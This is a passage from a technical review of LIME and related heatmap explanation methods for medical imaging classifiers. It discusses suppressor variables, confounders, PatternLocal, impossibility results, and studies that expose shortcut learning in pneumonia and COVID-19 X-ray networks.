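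LIME measures how the model's prediction changes across 1,000 altered copies of one scan. Hiding a nodule in the image does not change the patient's disease, so the resulting change in the prediction does not show a causal link between the two. The alteration is also artificial, because LIME replaces the nodule with a flat patch instead of the tissue that would be there if the patient were healthy.

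Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) write in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that LIME and similar methods "compute correlations between individual features" to approximate a network's predictions. They warn that explanations can be wrong if they do not separate correlation from causation. The network itself learned correlations from observational data, so it could use anything that happened to accompany the label, and LIME cannot distinguish the signs of disease from the rest.

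The word is misleading as a description of LIME's own procedure because it suggests that a region might get a high coefficient merely because it tends to be visible when a truly influential region is. LIME decides whether to show each region by a separate coin flip, so this can happen only by chance. Separately, a coefficient can be a poor summary if R² is low or the network reacts oddly to the fill.

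### A region that helps without showing the disease

Suppose that a scanner makes some images brighter than others. Let d be the brightness that it gives the whole image, and let s be the extra brightness that the disease adds to one region. The lesion region then has brightness

x₁ = s + d,

and the background has brightness

x₂ = d.

The scanner's settings have nothing to do with the disease, so nobody could diagnose a patient from the background alone. The lesion region alone is an imperfect guide, because it may be bright from disease or from the scanner. But the difference

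x₁ − x₂ = s

recovers the signal exactly, so an ideal network uses the background. The background is a suppressor variable, a feature that improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature although it is itself unrelated to the label.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a noisier version. The label, +1 or −1, adds to x₁ only, and both features contain random noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of c. The best possible classifier is linear, and its weights satisfy

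w₂ / w₁ = −c · σ₁ / σ₂.

In one illustration, the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8. The useless feature, x₂, gets a weight of −1.01 for every 1 that the informative feature, x₁, gets. A classifier is right in about 87% of cases with only x₁, about 97% of cases with both features, and half of cases with only x₂.

For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a region is the region's weight multiplied by the difference between its brightness and the fill. With the ideal prediction x₁ − x₂ and a fill of brightness r, the coefficients are

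β₁ = x₁ − r and β₂ = r − x₂.

In a patient with s = 0.2 and d = 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the lesion region has a brightness of 0.6 and the background 0.4.

| Fill | Lesion region | Background | What a positive-only map highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.6 | −0.4 | the lesion region |
| Mid-grey | 0.1 | 0.1 | both equally |
| White | −0.4 | 0.6 | the background |
| Each region's mean colour | 0 | 0 | nothing |

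The network is the same in every row and makes no mistakes. For the black, grey and white fills, the surrogate also fits perfectly, so R² does not reveal a problem. A reader of the white-fill map would think that the network had missed the lesion and diagnosed healthy tissue. The black-fill map looks reassuring, yet the network still depends on the background. Colouring the negative coefficients as well would make the background visible in both maps.

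Wilming and colleagues conclude that LIME gives importance to suppressors. They base this on an earlier proof for tabular data, where LIME adds random noise to the features and its coefficients are roughly proportional to the model's slopes. On images, the conclusion depends on the fill, which can make the suppressor's coefficient positive, negative or zero.

Tests of faithfulness can't detect this problem because they measure influence on the prediction, as the map does, and the background does influence the prediction. In the example with 97% accuracy, removing the background lowers the accuracy to 87%, so the background will count as important in a test that removes regions and measures the loss of performance.

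Plausible suppressors are easy to find. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) mentions background pixels that reveal the lighting in a photograph, and brain tissue around a lesion that helps a network work out what the lesion is covering. Radiologists do something similar when they compare a suspicious spot with the tissue around it.

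It is less clear how often this affects heatmaps of real scans. Haufe and colleagues say suppressors occur widely in real-world data, but *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) cautions that their effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

### When the surrogate has to score the suppressor

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the problem to a non-linear case. Their example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor, d:

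x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d.

The label is positive if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. Computer scientists call this pattern XOR. Again x₃ says nothing about the label, but the ideal classifier needs it to remove d from the other two features. It uses the sign of

(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂.

A linear surrogate that is accurate close to one case has to match the slopes of this formula there. Up to a common factor, they are

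s₂ for x₁, s₁ for x₂, and s₁ − s₂ for x₃.

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the two signals are equal. With s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the weights are −1, 2 and 3, so the suppressor gets the largest. It does so in every case with a negative label, because the signals then have opposite signs and their difference is larger than either signal. A better fit or more copies would not change this, since the weights correctly describe the classifier near that case.

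### How PatternLocal converts the weights

Gjølbye and colleagues propose a correction called PatternLocal. It starts from the weights w of a surrogate, which can come from LIME. It then describes each training image by the same regions and calculates the surrogate's score ỹ for it, the sum of each region's value multiplied by its weight. Finally, it measures how closely each region varies with that score across the training images, giving more weight to images that resemble the one being explained:

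aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ).

Cov is the covariance, which is zero if two quantities have no linear relationship. Var is the variance, and λ is a penalty that stabilises the result. The new score for region j is aⱼ.

In the brightness example, ỹ = x₁ − x₂ = s. The background does not vary with s, so it scores 0, while the lesion region scores 1 (if λ is 0). In the XOR case with weights of −1, 2 and 3, the scores are proportional to −1, 2 and 0.

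The XOR derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, although PatternLocal is supposed to concentrate on similar images. Making the explanation more local can undo the correction, because when only very similar images count, the correlations that reveal the suppressor weaken and the scores move back towards the surrogate's original weights. This had little effect in Gjølbye and colleagues' simulation of the XOR case, where the suppressor's average score was close to zero.

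### Results on artificial shapes and artificial lesions

Gjølbye and colleagues first tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of artificial images in which the shapes that determine the label are known. They used 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, with T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. The networks they used were at least 90% accurate. In some versions, the noise was correlated between neighbouring pixels, which turns background pixels into suppressors.

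PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods, including LIME, when the label depended on a combination of two shapes or when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and correlated noise, two simple edge filters that don't use the network did as well or better.

Removing suppressors does not explain all of PatternLocal's improvement over LIME. By eye, its advantage was largest with uncorrelated noise, where there are no suppressors to remove. Using the training images may have made its maps less noisy. In a separate XOR experiment, though, the gap between the two methods widened as the share of correlated noise rose, as expected if PatternLocal was also removing suppressors.

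The second test used 7,500 brain MRI slices with artificial lesions, made the same way as those of Oliveira and colleagues. PatternLocal and LIME both used superpixels from the SLIC algorithm. In the next table, "distance" is how far a map's scores would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. "Share outside" is the part of the total score outside the lesions. Lower values are better on both measures.

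| Method | Distance, whole map | Share outside, whole map | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

On the whole maps, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME, and both were worse than all seven other methods, including the edge filters. When Gjølbye and colleagues counted only scores above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, PatternLocal had the smallest distance of all nine methods and selected an average of 2.5 superpixels per slice, compared with 4.5 for LIME. They argue that this comparison is more realistic because people look mainly at the strongest regions. That is reasonable, but even these regions had 83% of their score outside the lesions, partly because superpixels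 don't follow lesion borders. They conclude that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" on both benchmarks, which does not fit these numbers.

The tuning also favoured PatternLocal, since the researchers tuned four of its settings but only one of LIME's. They chose each method's settings by comparing its maps with the known shapes or lesions in a validation set. A hospital could not do this for either method, because it has no images for which it knows the correct map.

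### What PatternLocal assumes

PatternLocal needs representative training data, including enough images similar to the one being explained. A hospital with a commercial product will rarely have the vendor's training images, so PatternLocal is less convenient than LIME.

It also needs each region to cover the same anatomy in every image. If region 12 is the top of the left lung in one patient and part of the heart in another, its covariance with the surrogate's score is meaningless. Gjølbye and colleagues think this assumption suits medical imaging, where standardised views are common. It is plausible for aligned brain scans, but it would be much harder to defend for lung CT, because slices can come from different heights in the chest and a nodule can appear almost anywhere in the lung.

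PatternLocal also makes a less obvious assumption, that the network uses the suppressor properly. If a cruder network ignores the background and outputs x₁ alone, LIME correctly gives the background a coefficient of zero. But PatternLocal calculates the covariance between x₂ and x₁, which is not zero because both contain d. If s and d have equal variance, the lesion region gets a score of 1 and the background gets 0.5, even though the background neither affects this network nor contains information about the disease.

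### A marker and a disease with a common source

Unlike a suppressor, a hospital marker can be strongly associated with the disease. The association comes from a confounder, a variable that influences both of them. Here the confounder is the hospital:

```
hospital ──→ marker ───→ image ──→ network's output
    └──────→ disease ──────↑
```

The arrow from hospital to disease stands for the mix of patients, since a cancer centre sees more people with cancer than a general hospital does. It does not mean that the hospital makes people ill.

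Suppose that 80 of 100 patients at the cancer centre have the disease, and that all their scans have a marker. At the general hospital, 20 of 100 patients have it, and no scan has a marker. A network that uses only the marker to predict the disease will be right for 80% of the patients. LIME will correctly highlight the marker, because hiding it changes the output. Yet within each hospital, the marker does not distinguish patients who are ill from those who are not. If the cancer centre stopped using markers, the network would classify all its patients as healthy and be right for only 20% of them.

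PatternLocal is designed to remove regions that have no association with the label. It would not remove the marker from the map, because the marker is associated with the label and varies with the output across the training images.

Wilming and colleagues point out that explanation methods do not distinguish confounders from suppressors, so both may appear as important regions. Anyone repairing the network needs to tell them apart, because training it to ignore the marker, a confounder, would make it safer at other hospitals, while training it to ignore a background that corrects for brightness, a suppressor, would make it worse. The map alone can't show which repair is right, because that depends on how the disease, the scanner and the hospital produced the images.

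### Where the network looked for evidence, but not what it found

Even if a highlighted region contains a lesion, the map doesn't show which property of the region influenced the prediction. *LIMEcraft* notes that the location of LIME's most important superpixel does not fully reveal whether the model learned the correct features. A superpixel over a nodule contains a texture, an outline, an average brightness and perhaps some scanner noise. The network might respond to the nodule's spiky edge, which a radiologist would consider relevant, or to a brightness that depends on the scanner.

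Comparing fills gives a partial answer. If a region's coefficient is near zero with the default fill, which preserves average brightness, but large with a black fill, the network may be using brightness or reacting to the black patch itself. A cleaner test would be to change one property of the nodule at a time, for example by brightening it without altering its texture, and run the network again.

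### What would count as a correct explanation?

Haufe and colleagues think problems like these persist because researchers rarely define what an explanation should establish. They use a criterion called the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the target, here the disease. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all lack it.

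They argue that the property is necessary, but not sufficient, for most uses of heatmaps. A doctor may reject a network because the heatmap highlights healthy background, even when the network is using that background sensibly. A researcher looking for new signs of a disease may spend years studying a highlighted region that has no connection with the disease. Changing a highlighted feature in a patient may have no effect on the disease, even if it changes the prediction.

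Defenders of LIME can reply that it was never meant to show a causal link to the disease. If the question is which regions the network uses, LIME is right to score the suppressor. A developer who trusted a map that left out the suppressor, and deleted the background to save memory, would ruin the network's predictions. Haufe and colleagues accept that some people, such as developers who want to remove unused features, need this information.

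Janzing and colleagues show what can go wrong when a method relies on correlations in the data. They take two features that are always both 0 or both 1, and a model that outputs the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, a version of Shapley values that fills in missing features from cases with matching values credits each feature with 0.25. A version that fills them in independently gives 0.5 to the feature the model uses and 0 to the other. Janzing and colleagues defend the independent version because it describes what happens when someone changes the model's inputs. LIME's coin flips also vary each feature independently of the others.

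The two camps partly disagree about what "changing a feature" means. If someone turns up the scanner's brightness, x₁ and x₂ both rise, and the output x₁ − x₂ stays the same. If someone edits only the background of the finished image, the output changes. A hospital replacing its scanner needs to know the effect of the first kind of change. LIME measures the effect of the second, which is useful if the hospital plans to crop or blank out the background before analysis.

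The association criterion also has a problem, which the XOR example shows. In that example, x₁ alone is unrelated to the label, because a positive s₁ is equally likely with either label, and the same is true of x₂. Under a literal reading of the criterion, PatternLocal should not score x₁ or x₂, the two features that Gjølbye and colleagues want it to find. Allowing features that are informative only in combination would fix this, but it would also readmit the suppressor, which is informative in combination with the others. Telling the suppressor apart from x₁ and x₂ requires knowing that s₁ and s₂ determine the label and d does not. Haufe and colleagues themselves argue that even a simple model cannot be interpreted properly without such knowledge of how the data came about.

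They recommend that developers first find out what users need to know, then state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. They accuse Ribeiro and colleagues of treating the LIME algorithm itself as the definition of importance. This is slightly unfair, because Ribeiro and colleagues did test whether LIME recovered the words that simple text classifiers relied on. But they could not test whether LIME found the words truly related to the label, because their test had no correct answer for those. That relationship is closer to what a doctor wants to know about a scan.

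### Impossibility results

Even conclusions about the network can be unreliable. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

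Bilodeau and colleagues consider someone who uses such a score to decide whether a network responds to small changes in a feature. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising a network that does respond, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that does not. If the possible networks are flexible enough, then in the worst case

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A rule that correctly identifies 90% of the networks that respond would also wrongly flag at least 90% of those that do not, which is no better than guessing. The proof constructs networks that behave differently near the image but get the same score, because the score also depends on how they behave far from the image.

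The theorem does not cover LIME, but LIME has a related weakness. In the earlier three-superpixel example, two networks had identical maps even though hiding the border affected the networks very differently. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested LIME in their experiments. It sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but it was close to chance on three sets of small images, as were the other methods.

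These image results are weak evidence about the usual LIME heatmap. Bilodeau and colleagues treated every pixel as a separate feature, added random noise instead of hiding superpixels, and used only 100 samples per explanation. Their smallest images have 784 pixels, so LIME had to estimate at least 784 coefficients from 100 samples. Estimating 60 coefficients, one per superpixel, from 1,000 altered copies of an image is much easier.

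*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary feature scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues assume complicated functions. The paper proposes scoring groups of features together. For the both-signs network, a score for the pair could show that the network needs both a nodule and a swollen lymph node, which LIME's separate coefficients of 0.5 do not show.

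Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly by running it many times. Assuming a limit on how sharply the model's output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to find out whether it responds to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. But running the model, however many times, would not show why the watermark was on the scan.

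## Detecting reliance on the wrong cue: heatmaps compared with direct tests

The hospital marker in the earlier examples was imaginary, but researchers have found real networks using similar shortcuts. Accuracy often fails to reveal these shortcuts because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, test images often contain the same cue as the training images. The network then keeps scoring well until it is used on patients for whom the cue is absent or means something else.

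### Pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital

An early example comes from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana.

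With such a large difference, knowing the hospital is almost enough to rank the X-rays well. The researchers scored each model by how reliably it ranked X-rays with pneumonia above those without (0.5 is chance). A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, without using the images, scored 0.861. A DenseNet-121 trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored higher, but only when the test set also included both.

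| Test X-rays | Score |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (not used in training) | 0.815 |

Recognising the hospital can't help rank patients within one hospital, so a good part of the 0.931 score probably came from telling the hospitals apart. The Indiana score is less certain because only 39 of those X-rays had a pneumonia label.

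Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided the network's last feature map into 49 regions, an average of about 36 of them each identified NIH with at least 95% certainty.

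LIME can miss this kind of shortcut even when the network depends heavily on the hospital. If dozens of regions each reveal the hospital, hiding half of them hardly changes the output, and every superpixel gets a coefficient near zero, as with the tumour that filled a whole slide. The number of separate clues may be smaller than 36, though, because each region of a late feature map also depends on the pixels around it.

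The problem can also arise within a single hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from those of its emergency department without error on 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department stored its X-rays with inverted colours.

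### COVID-19 networks that failed at other hospitals

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained networks on COVID-19 X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this situation in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH.

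Their networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on the other dataset, although both the positive and the negative Spanish images came from one region. Using simpler networks did not close the gap. Counting only the Spanish patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 did not close it either, so differences in how the two datasets defined a positive case did not explain it.

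To find out what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that uses many real X-rays as baselines instead of one blank image. The maps often highlighted arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that mark left and right, but they sometimes highlighted the lungs too. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, wrote that the models "ignored clinically significant indicators", a stronger claim than these maps support.

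### LIME and six other methods on COVID-19 CT scans

LIME played a larger part in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bias Detection in COVID CT-Scan Classifiers* (Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva, 2021), which used 746 CT slices that others had extracted from COVID-19 papers. Some of the COVID-19 slices still had letters or coloured marks from the original figures. The researchers applied LIME, with about 15 superpixels per slice, and six other heatmap methods to a VGG16, an EfficientNet and two DenseNet169 networks.

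On one slice, the maps for VGG16 highlighted a red letter "D" in the top left corner. On a slice without coloured marks, they highlighted the bottom of the image, where the table under the patient was visible. VGG16 behaved similarly on many other slices. No one could have detected this from its accuracy on the validation images, which was 83.1%.

The case suits heatmaps because the cue was compact, visible and obviously not part of the body. The evidence that the network relied on it is fairly good. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients agreed with LIME without hiding any superpixels, so a strange reaction to LIME's fill can't explain the result. But Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues confirmed the maps mainly with other maps, and one of these, Squaregrid, is LIME with squares in place of superpixels. They don't report painting over the "D" and running the network again, which would have taken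 a few minutes.

They also inferred from the two DenseNets, without enough evidence, that a slight improvement in accuracy can mean that a network has overcome a bias. One network had a validation accuracy of 89.8% and its maps highlighted the "D", while the other had 90.7% and its maps highlighted the lungs. The validation set had only 118 images, so the difference is a single slice, and both networks were right on 80.3% of the test set. The comparison does show that two equally accurate networks of the same architecture can differ in whether a cue appears on their maps.

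Without a further test, readers can easily blame the network when the heatmap itself may be wrong. Meske and Bunde (2020), in *Transparency and Trust in Human-AI-Interaction*, ran LIME on networks that detect malaria in blood cells and concluded that the networks sometimes used irrelevant parts of the image, even for correct predictions. They may be right, but their only evidence was LIME's highlights. Poudel and Veksler also had only LIME's highlights, which fell outside the lung in misread CT slices.

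### Planting a cue to see whether the map finds it

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by adding the shortcut themselves. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays after adding an artificial cue to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. The cue was a hospital tag in the corner, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanted strip covering the lower part of the image.

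They tested LIME with its default settings, along with SHAP, Grad-CAM and two other post hoc methods, on a ResNet50. They selected up to 100 images on which adding or removing the cue changed the network's answer, so they knew that the network relied on it. The main score was

sensitivity = (cue pixels among the top 10% of the map) / (all cue pixels).

SHAP did best among the post hoc methods, and Sun and colleagues recommend it over the others, including LIME, for checking a finished network. It was extremely good at finding the tag, which often fitted inside one of its regions, but did poorly on the vertical lines. Long, thin cues should be difficult for LIME too, because they cross many superpixels, so each one gets only a small share of the credit.

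The best overall balance came from Attri-Net, a network that draws a map for each disease and makes its prediction from those maps. The follow-up paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays with an enlarged heart, and the text was legible in the network's general picture of that condition. Faint traces also appeared in its picture of oedema, a related condition whose images had not been deliberately tagged, so a shortcut for one diagnosis can apparently affect another. Attri-Net cannot be used to inspect an existing product, because a developer has to build and train the classifier that way from the start.

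### When nobody knows what to look for

Sun and colleagues knew what the cue was and looked at images that contained it. A hospital checking a product usually doesn't know whether there is a shortcut or what it might look like. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as cues.

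They did not test LIME. They compared three classes of explanation:

- Heatmaps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.
- Concept activation (TCAV), in which the user supplies example images of a concept, such as a hospital tag, and the method measures how strongly a label depends on it.
- Training point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

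They compared heatmaps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The next table gives the results for a tag planted on hand X-rays of children before puberty. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in the image: map of a network that uses the tag, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
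| No tag in the image: map of a network that uses the tag, against the map of a normal network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag in the image: map of a normal network, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was there (first row), but they highlighted it almost as much for networks that ignored it (third row). A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the network used it. This may be less of a problem for LIME, because hiding a tag that the network ignores should leave the output unchanged, unless the network reacts to the fill.

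Adebayo and colleagues take the second row as evidence that maps of images without the tag give no warning, but that is hard to judge from these numbers. A similarity below 0.4 is weak by their rule of thumb, so three of the four methods produced rather different maps for the two kinds of network. But normal networks also differ from one another after retraining, and without a comparison of two normal networks we can't tell whether 0.37 is unusual. A user with one network and one map would have even less evidence.

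How visible the cue was mattered as much as whether the researchers already knew about it. All the heatmap methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes if someone tested for them, but not the blur. Its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist bones, didn't reveal the shortcut. Training point ranking depended on choosing a test image that contained the cue.

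The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and some participants were told about possible shortcuts. These are the median answers:

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Network with a shortcut, not told | Network with a shortcut, told |
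|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only people who rejected the faulty network were those who knew about the possible shortcuts and had TCAV. The heatmap still helped somewhat. Among people who had not been told about the shortcuts, it lowered the median from 4 to 3 for the faulty network and left it at 4 for the normal one. But making people hesitate is not enough if the aim is to stop a hospital from using the faulty network.

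The students in the wolf and husky experiment did much better, although nobody had told them about the snow. Their task was easier because the snow covered a large part of several pictures they examined, and because they were asked directly how the classifier told the animals apart.

### Information that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) responds directly to these results. It first shows that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. On a toy task, heatmaps of pure random noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, close to the perfect score of 1.

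As an alternative, they trained a classifier, the detector, to tell from a heatmap whether a network relied on a planted cue. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, and made heatmaps with integrated gradients. They trained the detector on maps from 140 of these networks. Its score is its accuracy on maps from the other 60, where chance is 0.5. Watson and colleagues had used a similar idea to tell retrained X-ray networks apart.

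| Planted cue | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unaffected label and no cue | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unaffected label and no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Most surprisingly, on the 3D shapes, the detector was almost always right even for images that did not contain the cue and belonged to labels the cue was never attached to. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those images' maps that would help a person.

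The two papers can both be right, because a map can contain a faint pattern that a classifier learns from thousands of examples but a person never notices. The shortcut was unknown only in the sense that nobody described it to the detector, which had learned from 140 networks with known answers, all for the same cue. A hospital has one network and no such collection. The images were also simple and artificial, and Cardozo and colleagues did not use LIME, whose chance errors could hide a faint pattern.

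### What heatmaps do to clinicians' decisions

A map that reveals a shortcut helps only if the viewer draws the right conclusion from it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and assessed whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, they judged two cases without AI, six with AI predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

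University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which clinicians were randomly assigned to see AI predictions alone or with image-based explanations. Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, and their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with ordinary models and explanations. The biased models made them considerably less accurate. Explanations did not correct this, even though they revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

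The trial is the strongest evidence here that a heatmap can show a model's shortcut without leading people to act on that information. Heatmaps may still help developers, who are looking for faults and have time to compare hundreds of maps. A clinician is looking for disease and may well read a highlighted area as a place to search for it.

Trials of LIME are scarce. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of those eight studies randomly assigned 118 people to see LIME heatmaps, heatmaps from another method (layer-wise relevance propagation), or counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the network to change its answer. The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not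 medical experts, and a method that people trust more is not necessarily better at exposing a bad network.

Another of the eight studies measured how accurately 35 neurosurgeons made diagnoses from 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, respectively. The prediction clearly helped, but the extra 0.8 points with the heatmap could easily be chance.

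### Adding or removing the suspected cue

If a map or a radiologist raises a suspicion, the quickest check is to edit the scan and run the network again. DeGrave and colleagues did this with the letters that mark left and right:

1. Take one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, each with its own marker.
2. Swap the two markers and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the network on the original and edited versions and record the change in its log odds, the logarithm of the probability of COVID-19 divided by the probability of no COVID-19.
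4. Swap 1,000 random patches of the same size and check how often they change the output as much.

X-rays edited with real markers are far more realistic than LIME's half-hidden copies. The random patches show how much of the effect could come from cutting and pasting alone. In another test, the researchers moved the shoulders of a patient without COVID-19 to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in the COVID-positive X-rays.

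| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative patient's marker on the positive X-ray | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Positive patient's marker on the negative X-ray | +13.85 | multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

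The first two rows have opposite signs because one marker raised the odds and the other lowered them. We wouldn't expect this if the network simply reacted to any sharp white object, so the test shows that the style of the marker changed the network's output on these X-rays. The numbers come from individual images, so they don't show how often this happens.

Adebayo and colleagues' "spurious score" fills that gap. They add the cue to many images that lack it and that the network has not given the associated label, then calculate

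score = (images that switch to the associated label) / (all images edited).

They counted a network as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and label. A hospital could calculate the same score from the network's outputs alone, using a few hundred of its own scans and a copied marker. A low score indicates only that the network doesn't rely on that particular marker. It doesn't rule out other cues, such as the inverted colours at Mount Sinai, which nobody would have thought to test for before finding them.

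### Generated counterfactual images

A second approach can reveal cues that nobody has thought of. DeGrave and colleagues trained a CycleGAN, which has two image generators. G makes negative X-rays look positive, and F does the reverse. Two other networks are trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generators towards realistic changes. A penalty on the difference between F(G(x)) and x discourages unnecessary changes to the patient. Comparing an X-ray with its converted version then shows what separates positive from negative X-rays.

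The generators made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect for COVID-19. They also added or removed side markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the image borders. The COVID-19 networks, which were not used to train the generators, reliably gave the converted X-rays the opposite label.

This shows that the conversion alters features the networks use, and by enough to change their answers. It doesn't show which change was responsible, because the lungs, markers and borders all changed together, and a generator may also make changes too faint to see. The generators learn the differences between two collections of images, so they can reveal a cue that a particular network ignores. The marker swap was needed to link one of those differences to the networks' decisions. The method is also comparatively slow, since each CycleGAN took about a week to train.

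### Retraining without the cue

A developer who can retrain the network can measure how much of its accuracy depends on the shortcut. Breaking the link between the cue and the disease makes the cue useless, so it is not always necessary to erase it from the images. Zech and colleagues did this with the hospital as the cue. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals, and they trained a new network on each set.

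The second column of the next table follows from the percentages in the first. It shows the score someone would get if they knew which hospital each patient came from but never looked at an X-ray.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
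| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

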